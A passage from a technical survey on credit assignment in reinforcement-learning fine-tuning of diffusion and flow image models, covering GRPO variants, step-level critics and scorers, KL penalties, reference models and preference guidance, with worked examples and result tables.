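*Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025) brought group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from language modelling, to image generation. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images. The advantage of image $i$ is its reward, standardised within the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r(x_0^i, c) - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

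Suppose four images for one prompt score 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +2 | +1.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

Every denoising step of the first image then receives an advantage of +1.63. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this value is constant along the trajectory. The group mean replaces the separate value network that many older algorithms have to train.

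Standardising rewards puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 6.02, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.99 would produce the same four advantages as rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5.

The algorithm takes several gradient steps on each batch of images, so it has to limit how far the model moves from the version $p_{\text{old}}$ that generated them. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t^i\hat A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big), \qquad \rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i, c)},$$

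usually with a KL penalty as well. Once a good step has become more likely by the fraction $\varepsilon$, making it still more likely no longer raises the objective. *NormGuard* (2026) writes out $\log\rho$ as a difference of squared errors. It is the log-ratio of a denoising step, with $p_{\text{old}}$ in the place of the reference model.

This uniform credit works well, so a method that gives each step its own advantage has a strong baseline to beat. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised GenEval accuracy from 63 to 95 per cent and text-rendering accuracy from 59 to 92 per cent. *DanceGRPO* covers diffusion and flow models, for images and video, and reports improvements of up to 181 per cent over its baselines.

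### Making a flow sampler random

In flow models, time runs from $t = 1$ for pure noise to $t = 0$ for the finished image. The training samples are mixtures $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network estimates the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The usual sampler deterministically subtracts $h v_\theta$ from $x_t$ at each step of size $h$.

*CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies the algorithm to crystal structures, gives two reasons why this sampler is unsuitable. GRPO needs distinct trajectories to compare and a probability for each step to calculate $\rho$. Starting from different noise would produce distinct trajectories, but not the step probabilities.

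Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the deterministic step with a random one:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the sample. The extra term removes a little more of that noise than the deterministic sampler would, which offsets the fresh noise at the end. With an exact velocity and very small steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of samples at every noise level.

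The constant $a$ sets the overall amount of randomness. Because $\sigma_t$ is $3a$ at $t = 0.9$ and $a/3$ at $t = 0.1$, most of the exploration happens in the early steps. *Flow-GRPO* found that too little randomness makes training much less efficient. *ExploreNet* (2026) points out that this formula gives every prompt and every part of the image the same noise level at a given step, and trains the noise level instead.

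### A step's advantage is the change in value

Here $V$ is the value under the current model, with no KL penalty. Because the only reward arrives at the end, the action value of a step is the value of the sample it reaches, with $V(x_0) = r(x_0, c)$ for the finished image. The advantage is therefore

$$A(x_t, x_{t-1}) = Q(x_t, x_{t-1}) - V(x_t) = V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t).$$

This identity holds for any policy, including a partially trained one. The earlier identity for $A^*$ has the same form, but it applies to the optimal policy and includes the penalty.

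Suppose the image that scored 8 took three steps and its starting noise had a value of 6.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Uniform credit, before dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Second | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 | +2 |
| Last | 6.2 | 8.0 | +1.8 | +2 |

Uniform credit rewards the second step although it made a good result less likely. With $b$ as the group mean, the signal that a step receives splits into three parts:

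$$r - b = \underbrace{V(x_t) - b}_{\text{lead before the step}} + \underbrace{V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{r - V(x_{t-1})}_{\text{luck after the step}}.$$

For the second step, this is 0.5 − 0.3 + 1.8. As with DDPO, the lead and the luck add noise without biasing the average update, if we ignore the division by the group's standard deviation. Step-specific methods try to remove one or both, which requires extra samples, a scorer for noisy images or a second network.

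### Branching at a single step

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, remove the luck by making only one step random. The sampler runs deterministically from the starting noise to $x_k$, takes one random step, and then finishes deterministically. Repeating the random step $K$ times gives $K$ branches, each with its own finished image and reward:

$$R_k^i = r\big(\text{deterministic completion of } x_{k-1}^i,\; c\big), \qquad \hat A_k^i = \frac{R_k^i - \operatorname{mean}(R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_k)}.$$

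The scorer is applied only to finished images, so it doesn't need to be adapted to noisy ones. Sampling after the branch is deterministic, so $R_k^i$ is the exact value of $x_{k-1}^i$ for a model that finishes deterministically. Flow models normally sample this way after training, so this value is arguably more relevant than the value under the random sampler.

The lead a branch gets from favourable noise disappears only if all branches in its group start from the same $x_k$. The default set-up uses four starting noises with six branches each. If all 24 rewards share one mean, branches from favourable noise look better at every step. He et al. therefore also standardise rewards within each set of six, which they call seed grouping. This serves the same purpose as drawing both samples in a preference pair from a shared state, but it uses numerical rewards.

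Branching also let them measure how much each step affects the reward. Over 200 prompts, the spread in PickScore caused by one random step was largest at steps 0 to 2, the noisiest, and nearly zero at steps 6 to 8. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so late steps with almost no effect on the reward receive advantages as large as those of early steps. This happens because, for a small random step, the reward changes roughly linearly along its gradient $g$, and the standardised advantage becomes the component of the noise along $g$, whatever the length of $g$.

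The late steps even have more influence. With standardised advantages, the push on the velocity at time $t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{h(1-t)/t}$. For equal step sizes, it is nine times as strong at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. He and colleagues multiply each step's objective by its noise level $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, scaled to average 1, which makes the push proportional to $h$. By their own derivation, this weighting mainly corrects the imbalance in favour of the late steps, although they describe it as prioritising the early ones.

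This requires extra sampling. With ten denoising steps, finishing a branch from every step takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 further steps, compared with 10 for ordinary GRPO, so sampling takes about 4.5 times as much compute. The scorer also has to rate an image for every branch. The gradient updates need no extra compute.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Update steps | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
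| None | 0 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.88 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | about 2,000 | 0.95 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 |

TempFlow-GRPO's main benefit is faster training, since Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same credit, eventually performs almost as well. Each TempFlow-GRPO update needs more sampling, so counting updates overstates its advantage, but it is still faster in measured time. At higher resolutions, it reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 33 to 50 per cent of the training time. On PickScore, its final improvement was about 1.7 per cent over Flow-GRPO, or 1.0 per cent over a version with more stable standardisation.

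Noise weighting contributed the most to the gain on GenEval. After 1,200 steps, it had raised the score by 10 points, from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching contributed about 5 points and seed grouping 2. The weighting needs no additional images, so it adds far less computation than the other two changes.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) relates TempFlow-GRPO to vine sampling, an older technique that restarts a simulation several times from one state to get a steadier estimate of that state's value. The paper describes BranchGRPO as a variant whose branches split again.

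### Scoring the candidates while they are still noisy

Finishing every branch is unnecessary if the scorer can judge noisy samples. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a scorer from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium network, without its last three layers. It trains the scorer on 1.4 million human-labelled pairs with added noise, much as LPO does.

Their algorithm, Step-GRPO, draws $k$ candidates for the next sample from one noisy sample and standardises the scores $s$ among them:

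$$\hat A_t^i = \frac{s(x_{t-1}^i, c) - \operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}.$$

This extends the pairwise comparisons of SPO and LPO to a group and keeps the size of the differences as well as their order. The candidates share a starting point, so any lead from earlier steps is the same for all of them and cancels. They are scored before any later steps take place, so randomness in later steps doesn't affect the scores. The accuracy of the remaining differences depends entirely on whether the score tracks $V(x_{t-1})$, which is as uncertain here as it is for LPO's scorer.

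On pairs from the HPDv3 test set, the scorer's preferences matched people's 74.0 per cent of the time for clean images, 73.0 per cent at noise level 500 of 1,000 and 65.1 per cent at level 750. Candidates from one noisy sample resemble each other far more than the separate images in those pairs do, and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores can turn small scoring errors into advantages as large as those from real differences.

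The experiments separate the effect of the scorer from that of step-specific credit, because one version uses the new scorer with ordinary GRPO:

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| HPSv3 as scorer, uniform credit | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM as scorer, uniform credit | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM as scorer, Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

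With the same scorer, uniform credit produced 68 to 84 per cent of the full gain, depending on the measure. To reach a given reward, ordinary GRPO needed 2.5 times as many update steps as Step-GRPO and about 3.5 times as many GPU hours. Both versions processed 24 samples per round, but Step-GRPO compared them in groups of six on a single GPU, whereas ordinary GRPO combined results from four GPUs. Changing $k$ to 2 or 4 made little difference to the GPU hours, because with smaller groups the model learned more slowly per step but each step took less GPU time.

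### A critic on noisy samples

A critic is a network that estimates the value directly. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), the critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model, with a small added module that outputs a single number $V_\phi(x_t, t, c)$. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the final reward of the trajectory:

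$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(x_t, t, c) - r(x_0, c))^2\big].$$

Predicting the average minimises squared error, so a perfect critic outputs the expected reward under the current model. DRM's scorer is not guaranteed to do this, because it learns from existing images instead of the model's own trajectories.

The change in the critic's estimate over one step is $\delta_t = V_\phi(x_{t-1}) - V_\phi(x_t)$, with the actual reward in place of $V_\phi(x_0)$. A standard formula, generalised advantage estimation, combines the changes from this step and all later ones:

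$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t-1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t-2} + \dots + \lambda^{t-1}\,\delta_1.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the change in value over this step, so any error in the critic directly affects it. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving $r(x_0, c) - V_\phi(x_t)$. Liang and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$, reasoning that denoising trajectories are short and the reward arrives at the end.

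This choice corrects for how good the noisy sample already was before a step, but the step's advantage still includes luck from later steps. In the three-step example, the steps receive +2.0, +1.5 and +1.8, so the harmful second step still gets credit, though less than before. The critic therefore provides a better baseline for each noisy sample but does not isolate the contribution of a single step.

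A critic also removes the need to generate a group of images for each prompt. The method generates only one, so it can cover more prompts with the same number of images. DDPO also generates one image per prompt but has no critic, which makes it the closest comparison. A comparison with GRPO shows what groups achieve with the same number of images.

| Model and reward | DDPO | GRPO | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
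| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.2752 | 0.3779 | 0.3912 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval | 0.5455 | 0.5888 | 0.6392 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | 0.2246 | 0.3604 | 0.3642 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | diverged | 0.9620 | 0.9758 |

The critic performed much better than DDPO but only modestly better than GRPO, and its lead over GRPO nearly disappeared on the larger model. When the researchers trained that model on three rewards at once, the critic scored higher than GRPO on GenEval (0.924 versus 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 versus 0.339).

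Critics that decode a predicted clean image and judge it with an ordinary vision model performed worse than having no critic. They reached 0.332 to 0.361 on HPSv2.1, while GRPO without a critic reached 0.378. They were also slower than the latent critic, taking 28 to 35 seconds to compute values instead of 10, and 52 to 86 seconds per training step instead of 20.

Even the latent critic needs some training before the image generator starts to learn. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training only the critic for the first 15 rounds raised the final GenEval score from 0.542 to 0.639, while 100 rounds raised it only to 0.593. Giving the output module the noise level as an input raised HPSv2.1 on the larger model from 0.350 to 0.364. The critic still requires memory and computation for a second network about as large as the image generator.

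### Rewarding every predicted clean image

Some generators need only one to four steps. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* that rewarding only the final image works poorly for these models. Training on long trajectories allows more exploration, but it improves the images a model produces in many steps more than those it produces in one or two.

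The SDPO method assigns a reward to the predicted clean image at each step. In a few-step model this prediction is already sharp early on, so the image predicted at the fourth step can substitute for the output of a four-step run. To save time, SDPO queries the scorer on only three steps per trajectory: the first, the last, and the one whose prediction least resembles those two. It estimates the other rewards with a similarity-weighted average.

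With $\hat R_t$ as the reward of the clean image predicted on the way to $x_t$, the return from that step onwards is

$$\hat G_t = \hat R_t + \gamma\hat R_{t-1} + \dots + \gamma^t\hat R_0.$$

SDPO standardises this return with a running mean and standard deviation for each combination of step and prompt, and uses the result as $\hat A_t$. If the predictions along a trajectory score 5, 6 and 7 and $\gamma = 1$, the returns are 18, 13 and 7. Each return is the sum of the current and later scores, not the change in the expected final reward. SDPO therefore aims for high quality at every stage rather than only at the end, which makes sense for a model that users may stop after any number of steps.

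The loss is also not a plain policy gradient. SDPO generates two trajectories $a$ and $b$ from the same starting noise and fits the difference in their log-ratios to the difference in their advantages:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \Big(\frac{\lambda^{T-t-1}}{\eta}\,\Delta_t - \big(\hat A_t^a - \hat A_t^b\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the log-ratio of step $a$ minus that of step $b$, measured against the previous version of the model, and $\eta$ is a scale factor. The loss is similar to DPO's, but it sets a target size for this difference, while DPO only pushes it upwards. The factor $\lambda^{T-t-1}$ makes the initial updates smaller at later steps. If each $\hat A_t$ were the true advantage over its own noisy sample, the two trajectories could safely pass through different states. But SDPO's baseline depends only on the step and the prompt, so after the first step $\hat A_t$ still includes some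 of the lead from earlier steps.

The researchers trained SD-Turbo, a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, on animal prompts and tested it on new ones:

| Method | Aesthetic score, 1 step | Aesthetic score, 8 steps | PickScore, 1 step | PickScore, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.06 | 5.75 | 22.69 | 22.68 |
| D3PO | 6.29 | 6.12 | 22.64 | 23.00 |
| DDPO | 6.64 | 6.72 | 22.65 | 23.29 |
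| SDPO | 7.06 | 8.16 | 23.02 | 24.05 |

On PickScore, D3PO and DDPO improved the eight-step images but made the one-step images very slightly worse, which is the failure SDPO addresses. In an ablation that tests uniform credit more directly, copying the final reward to every step, with the rest of SDPO unchanged, slowed learning in both samples and GPU hours. Querying the scorer at every step also did worse than querying it three times and interpolating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the individual scores, which interpolation smooths out.

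### A different objective for each stage

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, object to using the preference reward at every step in the first place. They divide generation into three stages and give each its own reward:

| Stage | Reward for a step |
|---|---|
| Early | $\lambda_t\,\lVert x_t - x_T\rVert^2$, the squared distance from the starting noise |
| Middle | $r(x_0, c) + \Delta E_t\,\lVert\hat x_0(x_t) - \hat x_0(x_{t-1})\rVert^2$, the preference reward plus a bonus for changing the image |
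| Late | $-\tfrac12\lVert\hat x_0(x_t) - x_0^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$, closeness to the pretrained model's output |

The weight $\lambda_t$ grows as the noise falls. $\Delta E_t$ is the change in how well the predicted clean image matches the prompt, so the middle bonus favours large improvements in the match and penalises large declines. The first boundary falls where the ratio of signal to noise settles into a steady trend, and the second falls where the match to the prompt does the same. Detecting the boundaries requires extra scoring of predicted images but no extra trajectories.

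None of these rewards estimates how much a step improved the expected preference score. All steps in the middle stage still receive the same final reward, and only their bonuses differ.

Ordinary DDPO took 10.41 hours of training to reach a PickScore of 22.2, while DDPO with the full staged method took 6.59. The middle-stage reward alone took 8.95 hours, and adding the early stage reduced this to 6.81. However, a version with a fixed exploration reward at every stage took only 8.02 hours, so confining exploration and preference training to the middle steps does not by itself explain the speed-up.

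Leaving the preference reward out of the early steps is the opposite of what TempFlow-GRPO and LPO recommend. Yan and colleagues argue that the final image is so uncertain then that the reward gives little information about any one step. Their theorem shows that this uncertainty falls during denoising, but high uncertainty also means that a step has more left to influence. He and colleagues measured that influence in a branching experiment and found it greatest in the earliest steps. They used flow models and a sampler that adds most of its noise in those steps, but the stage-based ablation did not compare early steps with and without the preference reward. On present evidence, the case for excluding the early steps is weaker than the case for including them.

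### Training on the gradient of the score

An advantage measures how good one random step was. The algorithm therefore has to compare many steps to find a better direction, and most of the randomness in those steps is unrelated to the reward. If a score for noisy samples is differentiable, its gradient gives that direction in a single calculation.

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It attaches a few trainable inputs, called registers, to a frozen diffusion model. The registers read the model's internal features without altering them, and a small output module converts the result into a score for the expected final preference. The score is trained to rank pairs of noised images in the same order as an existing scorer ranks the clean originals, so people's choices influence the registers indirectly, through that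 scorer.

The registers preserve this ranking but do not estimate a calibrated reward. Subtracting the score at one noise level from the score at the next would not give a reliable advantage, because the two may be on different scales. The gradient at a single noise level avoids that comparison. For each noisy sample that the trained model visits, Feng and colleagues construct a target for the next one:

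$$\mu_{\text{target}} = \mu_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\operatorname{RMS}(\mu_{\text{ref}} - x_t)\,\hat g.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model's next sample, and $\hat g$ is the gradient of the score, scaled to unit size. The root-mean-square factor makes the correction proportional to the distance the reference model moves in that step, so $\alpha = 0.1$ shifts the target by a tenth of that distance. The loss is the squared distance between the trained model's next sample and this target. It contains no advantage, group or probability ratio, and works with a deterministic sampler.

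On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, the method outperformed online reinforcement learning with up to 33 times fewer GPU hours, a far larger reduction than any of the step-specific advantages achieved over uniform credit. Like TailorPO's gradient guidance, the method needs a score whose gradients are accurate as well as its rankings.

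## Choosing and using the reference model

Most step-level methods compare the trained model with a reference, usually a frozen copy of the pretrained generator. The reference is used in the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model, and in the log-ratio, where it sets the zero point of the implied advantage. A step has an implied advantage of zero when both models give it the same probability, whatever image it leads to.

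An implied advantage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference model. Suppose two possible next steps are worth 1 and 0, the reference model chooses each with probability 1/2, and $\beta = 1$. The implied advantages then equal the optimal model's log-ratios, which are 0.38 and −0.62. If we measure the same optimal model against a copy of itself, both become zero, although the first step is still worth more.

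### The limits of β

Preference losses multiply the log-ratio gap between winner and loser by $\beta$ before applying the sigmoid. Predicting the winner with 90 per cent confidence requires a product of 2.2, so the gap must be 0.22 when $\beta = 10$ but 22 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the model change a lot to fit each label, including the accidental ones. When $\beta$ is large, a slight change is enough to fit the labels, after which the gradient shrinks and the model keeps its pretrained behaviour. RoDiF showed both failures, changing too much and changing too little, on its obstacle task. Results for the discounted method of Yang, Chen and Zhou varied little over the range of $\beta$ they tried.

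*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* demonstrates overfitting on two-dimensional data with eight clusters, four of them labelled as preferred. A small network trained with Diffusion-DPO departed from the intended distribution, and after too much training it collapsed onto part of that distribution.

The learning rate and the number of updates also limit drift from the reference model. For its image models, the same paper kept Diffusion-DPO's usual $\beta$ but used an effective learning rate about 21 times lower than the original. Two models trained with the same $\beta$ can therefore drift by very different amounts.

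### Penalties on images, trajectories and steps

A KL penalty can compare the two models' finished images or their whole trajectories. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the trajectory penalty splits into one term per step:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

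If the means are 0.9 and 0.8 and $\sigma = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.125 for one step and 2.5 for 20 such steps. Penalising the whole chain is therefore equivalent to penalising every step, provided the noisy samples come from the trained model.

A penalty on finished images is looser than a penalty on trajectories. Suppose two routes lead to the same distribution of images, and the reference takes each half the time. A model that always takes one route has a trajectory penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and an image penalty of zero.

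Methods that optimise each step separately also have to assume something about the steps that follow. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on combining several objectives, assume that the reference model takes them. Values under a fixed model stay put during training, whereas values under the optimal policy depend on the policy we are trying to find. Yang and colleagues instead use the best attainable return and ignore later penalties. In the two-branch example with $\beta = 1$, these choices lead to different first steps:

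| Assumption about later steps | Chance of choosing A | Expected reward minus whole-chain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, counting the penalty | 61% | 1.240 |
| Taken by the reference model | 50% | 1.217 |
| Optimal, ignoring the penalty | 73% | 1.206 |

The differences in the last column are small here, but only the whole-chain objective reaches the optimum. Zhang and colleagues also take their noisy samples from a fixed dataset, so their penalty does not directly apply to samples that only the trained model produces.

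### Frozen and updated references

In the D3PO runs with human labels, Yang and colleagues made each epoch's model the reference for the next. The penalty then limits the movement within an epoch but not the total. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward, the model after $k$ rounds is

$$p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\exp\big(k\,r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a tenth of the $\beta$. For two options worth 1 and 0, with $\beta = 1$, the total drift grows while the movement per round shrinks:

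| Round | Chance of the better option | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.653 |

By this calculation, D3PO's $\beta$ of 0.1 would amount to 0.01 after ten epochs. Real training makes a limited number of updates per epoch and probably stops short of each optimum, so the training schedule limits drift more than $\beta$ does. Fresh human labels offer some protection, because people can reject visibly deteriorated images. But evaluators who check only for deformed hands may not notice that the images have become less varied.

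Updating the reference can still help. It produced most of the improvement Kang and colleagues achieved over Diffusion-DPO. A smaller $\beta$ with a frozen reference might have achieved part of the same gain, since it also lets the model move further from its starting point.

### The KL term in online group methods

Group methods such as Flow-GRPO compare the trained model with two others. Clipping limits its distance from $p_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the current batch. That version changes every round, so with clipping alone, drift can accumulate just as it can with an updated reference. A KL penalty against the frozen pretrained model limits the total drift.

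For Flow-GRPO's random sampler, substituting its step into the Gaussian formula gives the penalty for one step of size $h$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h\,(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. It therefore constrains the late steps most and leaves the model freer to change the early ones, which largely determine layout.

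Dropping the KL penalty removes the need to run the reference model during training. However, the remaining objective is maximised only by always producing the highest-scoring images, so only the length of training limits how far the model drifts from the reference. Standardised advantages add to the risk because they keep updates large even when the rewards in a group barely differ. The damage depends on what the reward leaves out. GenEval's reward checks objects, counts and colours, but does nothing to preserve style or variety. Chen and colleagues' block-pushing robot failed in a similar way under a weak KL penalty.

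### A step-level loss with a distance term

Zhang and colleagues derive a preference loss from their step-level objective. With the reference model taking all later steps, the scaled log-ratio equals $Q^{\text{ref}}$ minus the partition term. Subtracting the average of $Q^{\text{ref}}$ under the reference removes that term and leaves a KL divergence:

$$A^{\text{ref}} = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid x_t)\big).$$

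The reward of an image equals its starting value, $V^{\text{ref}}(x_T)$, plus the sum of these advantages. Zhang and colleagues drop the starting values, which is exact only if both images started from the same noise.

The rest follows Diffusion-DPO, with Jensen's inequality and artificially noised images. The result is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}} - d^w) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}} - d^l)\big]\Big),$$

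where $d = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two models' noise predictions. Expanding the squares shows what this regularising term does:

$$e_\theta - e_{\text{ref}} - d = -2\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})\cdot(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}).$$

The distance term cancels a squared distance already present in Diffusion-DPO. The table shows the effect in one dimension, where the reference predicts noise of 0 and the true noise is 1. Each entry is a contribution to the expression in square brackets, and lower values reduce the loss.

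| Trained model's prediction | Winner, Diffusion-DPO | Winner, with distance term | Loser, Diffusion-DPO | Loser, with distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | +2 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +3 | −6 | −3 | +6 |

In Diffusion-DPO, any sufficiently large error on the loser reduces the loss, even one in the direction of the loser's own noise. The distance term removes that incentive. Its drawback is that the loss on the winner keeps falling after the prediction passes the true noise. The experiments do not show which effect matters more, because Zhang and colleagues trained their models with DPOK instead of this loss.

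### Combining aligned models at sampling time

The same objective offers a way to combine models trained for different rewards. The optimal model for each reward is the reference reweighted by $\exp(Q^{\text{ref}}/\beta)$. Under a fixed reference, the action value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the action values. If the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the best step for the combined reward is

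$$p_w(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) \propto \prod_i p_i(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)^{w_i}.$$

For Gaussian steps this is another Gaussian, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2} = \sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_w = \sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i.$$

If two equally weighted models have means of 0.9 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, the combined mean is 0.58, which is closer to the less noisy model's mean. Sampling requires every aligned model at every step, but no further training or scorer.

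Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one model trained for prompt match, measured by ImageReward, and one for aesthetics, measured by VILA. They used 25 prompts with unusual colours, such as a pink banana, and 32 images per prompt. Each cell gives the ImageReward score, then the rescaled VILA score.

| Weight on prompt match | Averaging the models' parameters | Combining their steps |
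|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 / −0.12 | 0.65 / 0.02 |

The pretrained model scored 0.22 and −0.15. Combining steps took 10.1 seconds per image, twice as long as running one model, while two methods that use the rewards during sampling took 122 and 185 seconds.

The paper proves that the combination introduces no approximation error, but the proof requires the models to solve the step-level objective exactly from a common reference. DPOK optimises a different objective, and the two models used different sampler noise, so the results support the formula only as a practical rule. An earlier method, DeRaDiff, used the same sampling procedure without this justification.

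### The reference as a base for guidance

The reference can itself be one of the combined models. If the aligned model has weight $w$, the reference has weight $1-w$ and their variances are equal, the combined noise prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $w$ above 1, the sampler moves further from the reference than training did. The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* uses this form for preferences, with a Diffusion-DPO model as $\epsilon_\theta$, and calls the method PGD.

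Under the step-level objective, a guidance weight of $w$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $w$. A developer can therefore train with a large $\beta$, which keeps the model close to the reference, and adjust the distance afterwards by changing $w$. Guidance requires running the reference model during image generation as well, which doubles the sampling time.

A variant called cPGD drops the preference loss altogether. It fine-tunes one copy of the pretrained model on winners and another on losers, using ordinary denoising losses, and samples with

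$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-).$$

The reference model supplies the initial weights, and sampling adds the preference direction to its prediction. It no longer sets the zero point in a training loss. The table shows the share of images that scored higher than the pretrained model's, averaged over six scorers and two prompt sets.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
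|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| PGD | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| cPGD | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD added to a Diffusion-DPO model | 66.1% | 74.8% |

PGD outperformed Diffusion-DPO only on SDXL, while cPGD outperformed it on both models. The Diffusion-DPO results come from models released by its developers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Even with guidance, moving too far from the reference model reduces quality. Scores rose until the guidance weight reached about 6 and then fell, and large weights made images look less natural. Models trained for fewer steps lost less quality at high weights. A single model trained to reproduce cPGD's combined predictions avoids the extra computation during sampling, and it still beat the alternatives in the paper's comparison.

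### Degraded prompts instead of human labels

DDSPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, can obtain a signal for each step from the pretrained model alone. It takes a prompt $c$ and makes a worse version $c^-$, for example by deleting 40 to 70 per cent of its tokens. The pretrained model generates an image from each prompt, and training adds noise to both images. The reference's prediction under $c$ is the target for the winner, and its prediction under $c^-$ is the target to avoid for the loser:

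$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta\big[\|a^w\|^2 - \|\delta + a^l\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2\big]\Big).$$

The vector $a$ is the trained model's prediction minus the reference model's, both under the full prompt. The vector $\delta$ is the reference model's prediction under the full prompt minus its prediction under the degraded prompt, for the loser's noisy sample.

The reference is both the winner's target and the baseline, so the winner's term can only keep the model close to the reference. All the improvement comes from moving away from the degraded prediction. If both sides used the same noisy sample, the bracket would reduce to $-2\,\delta\cdot a$. Training would then push the model in the direction that guidance uses at sampling time, but with the degraded prompt instead of the empty one.

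Kim and colleagues used 200,000 prompts and tested how well four models followed instructions. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, measures the match between image and prompt.

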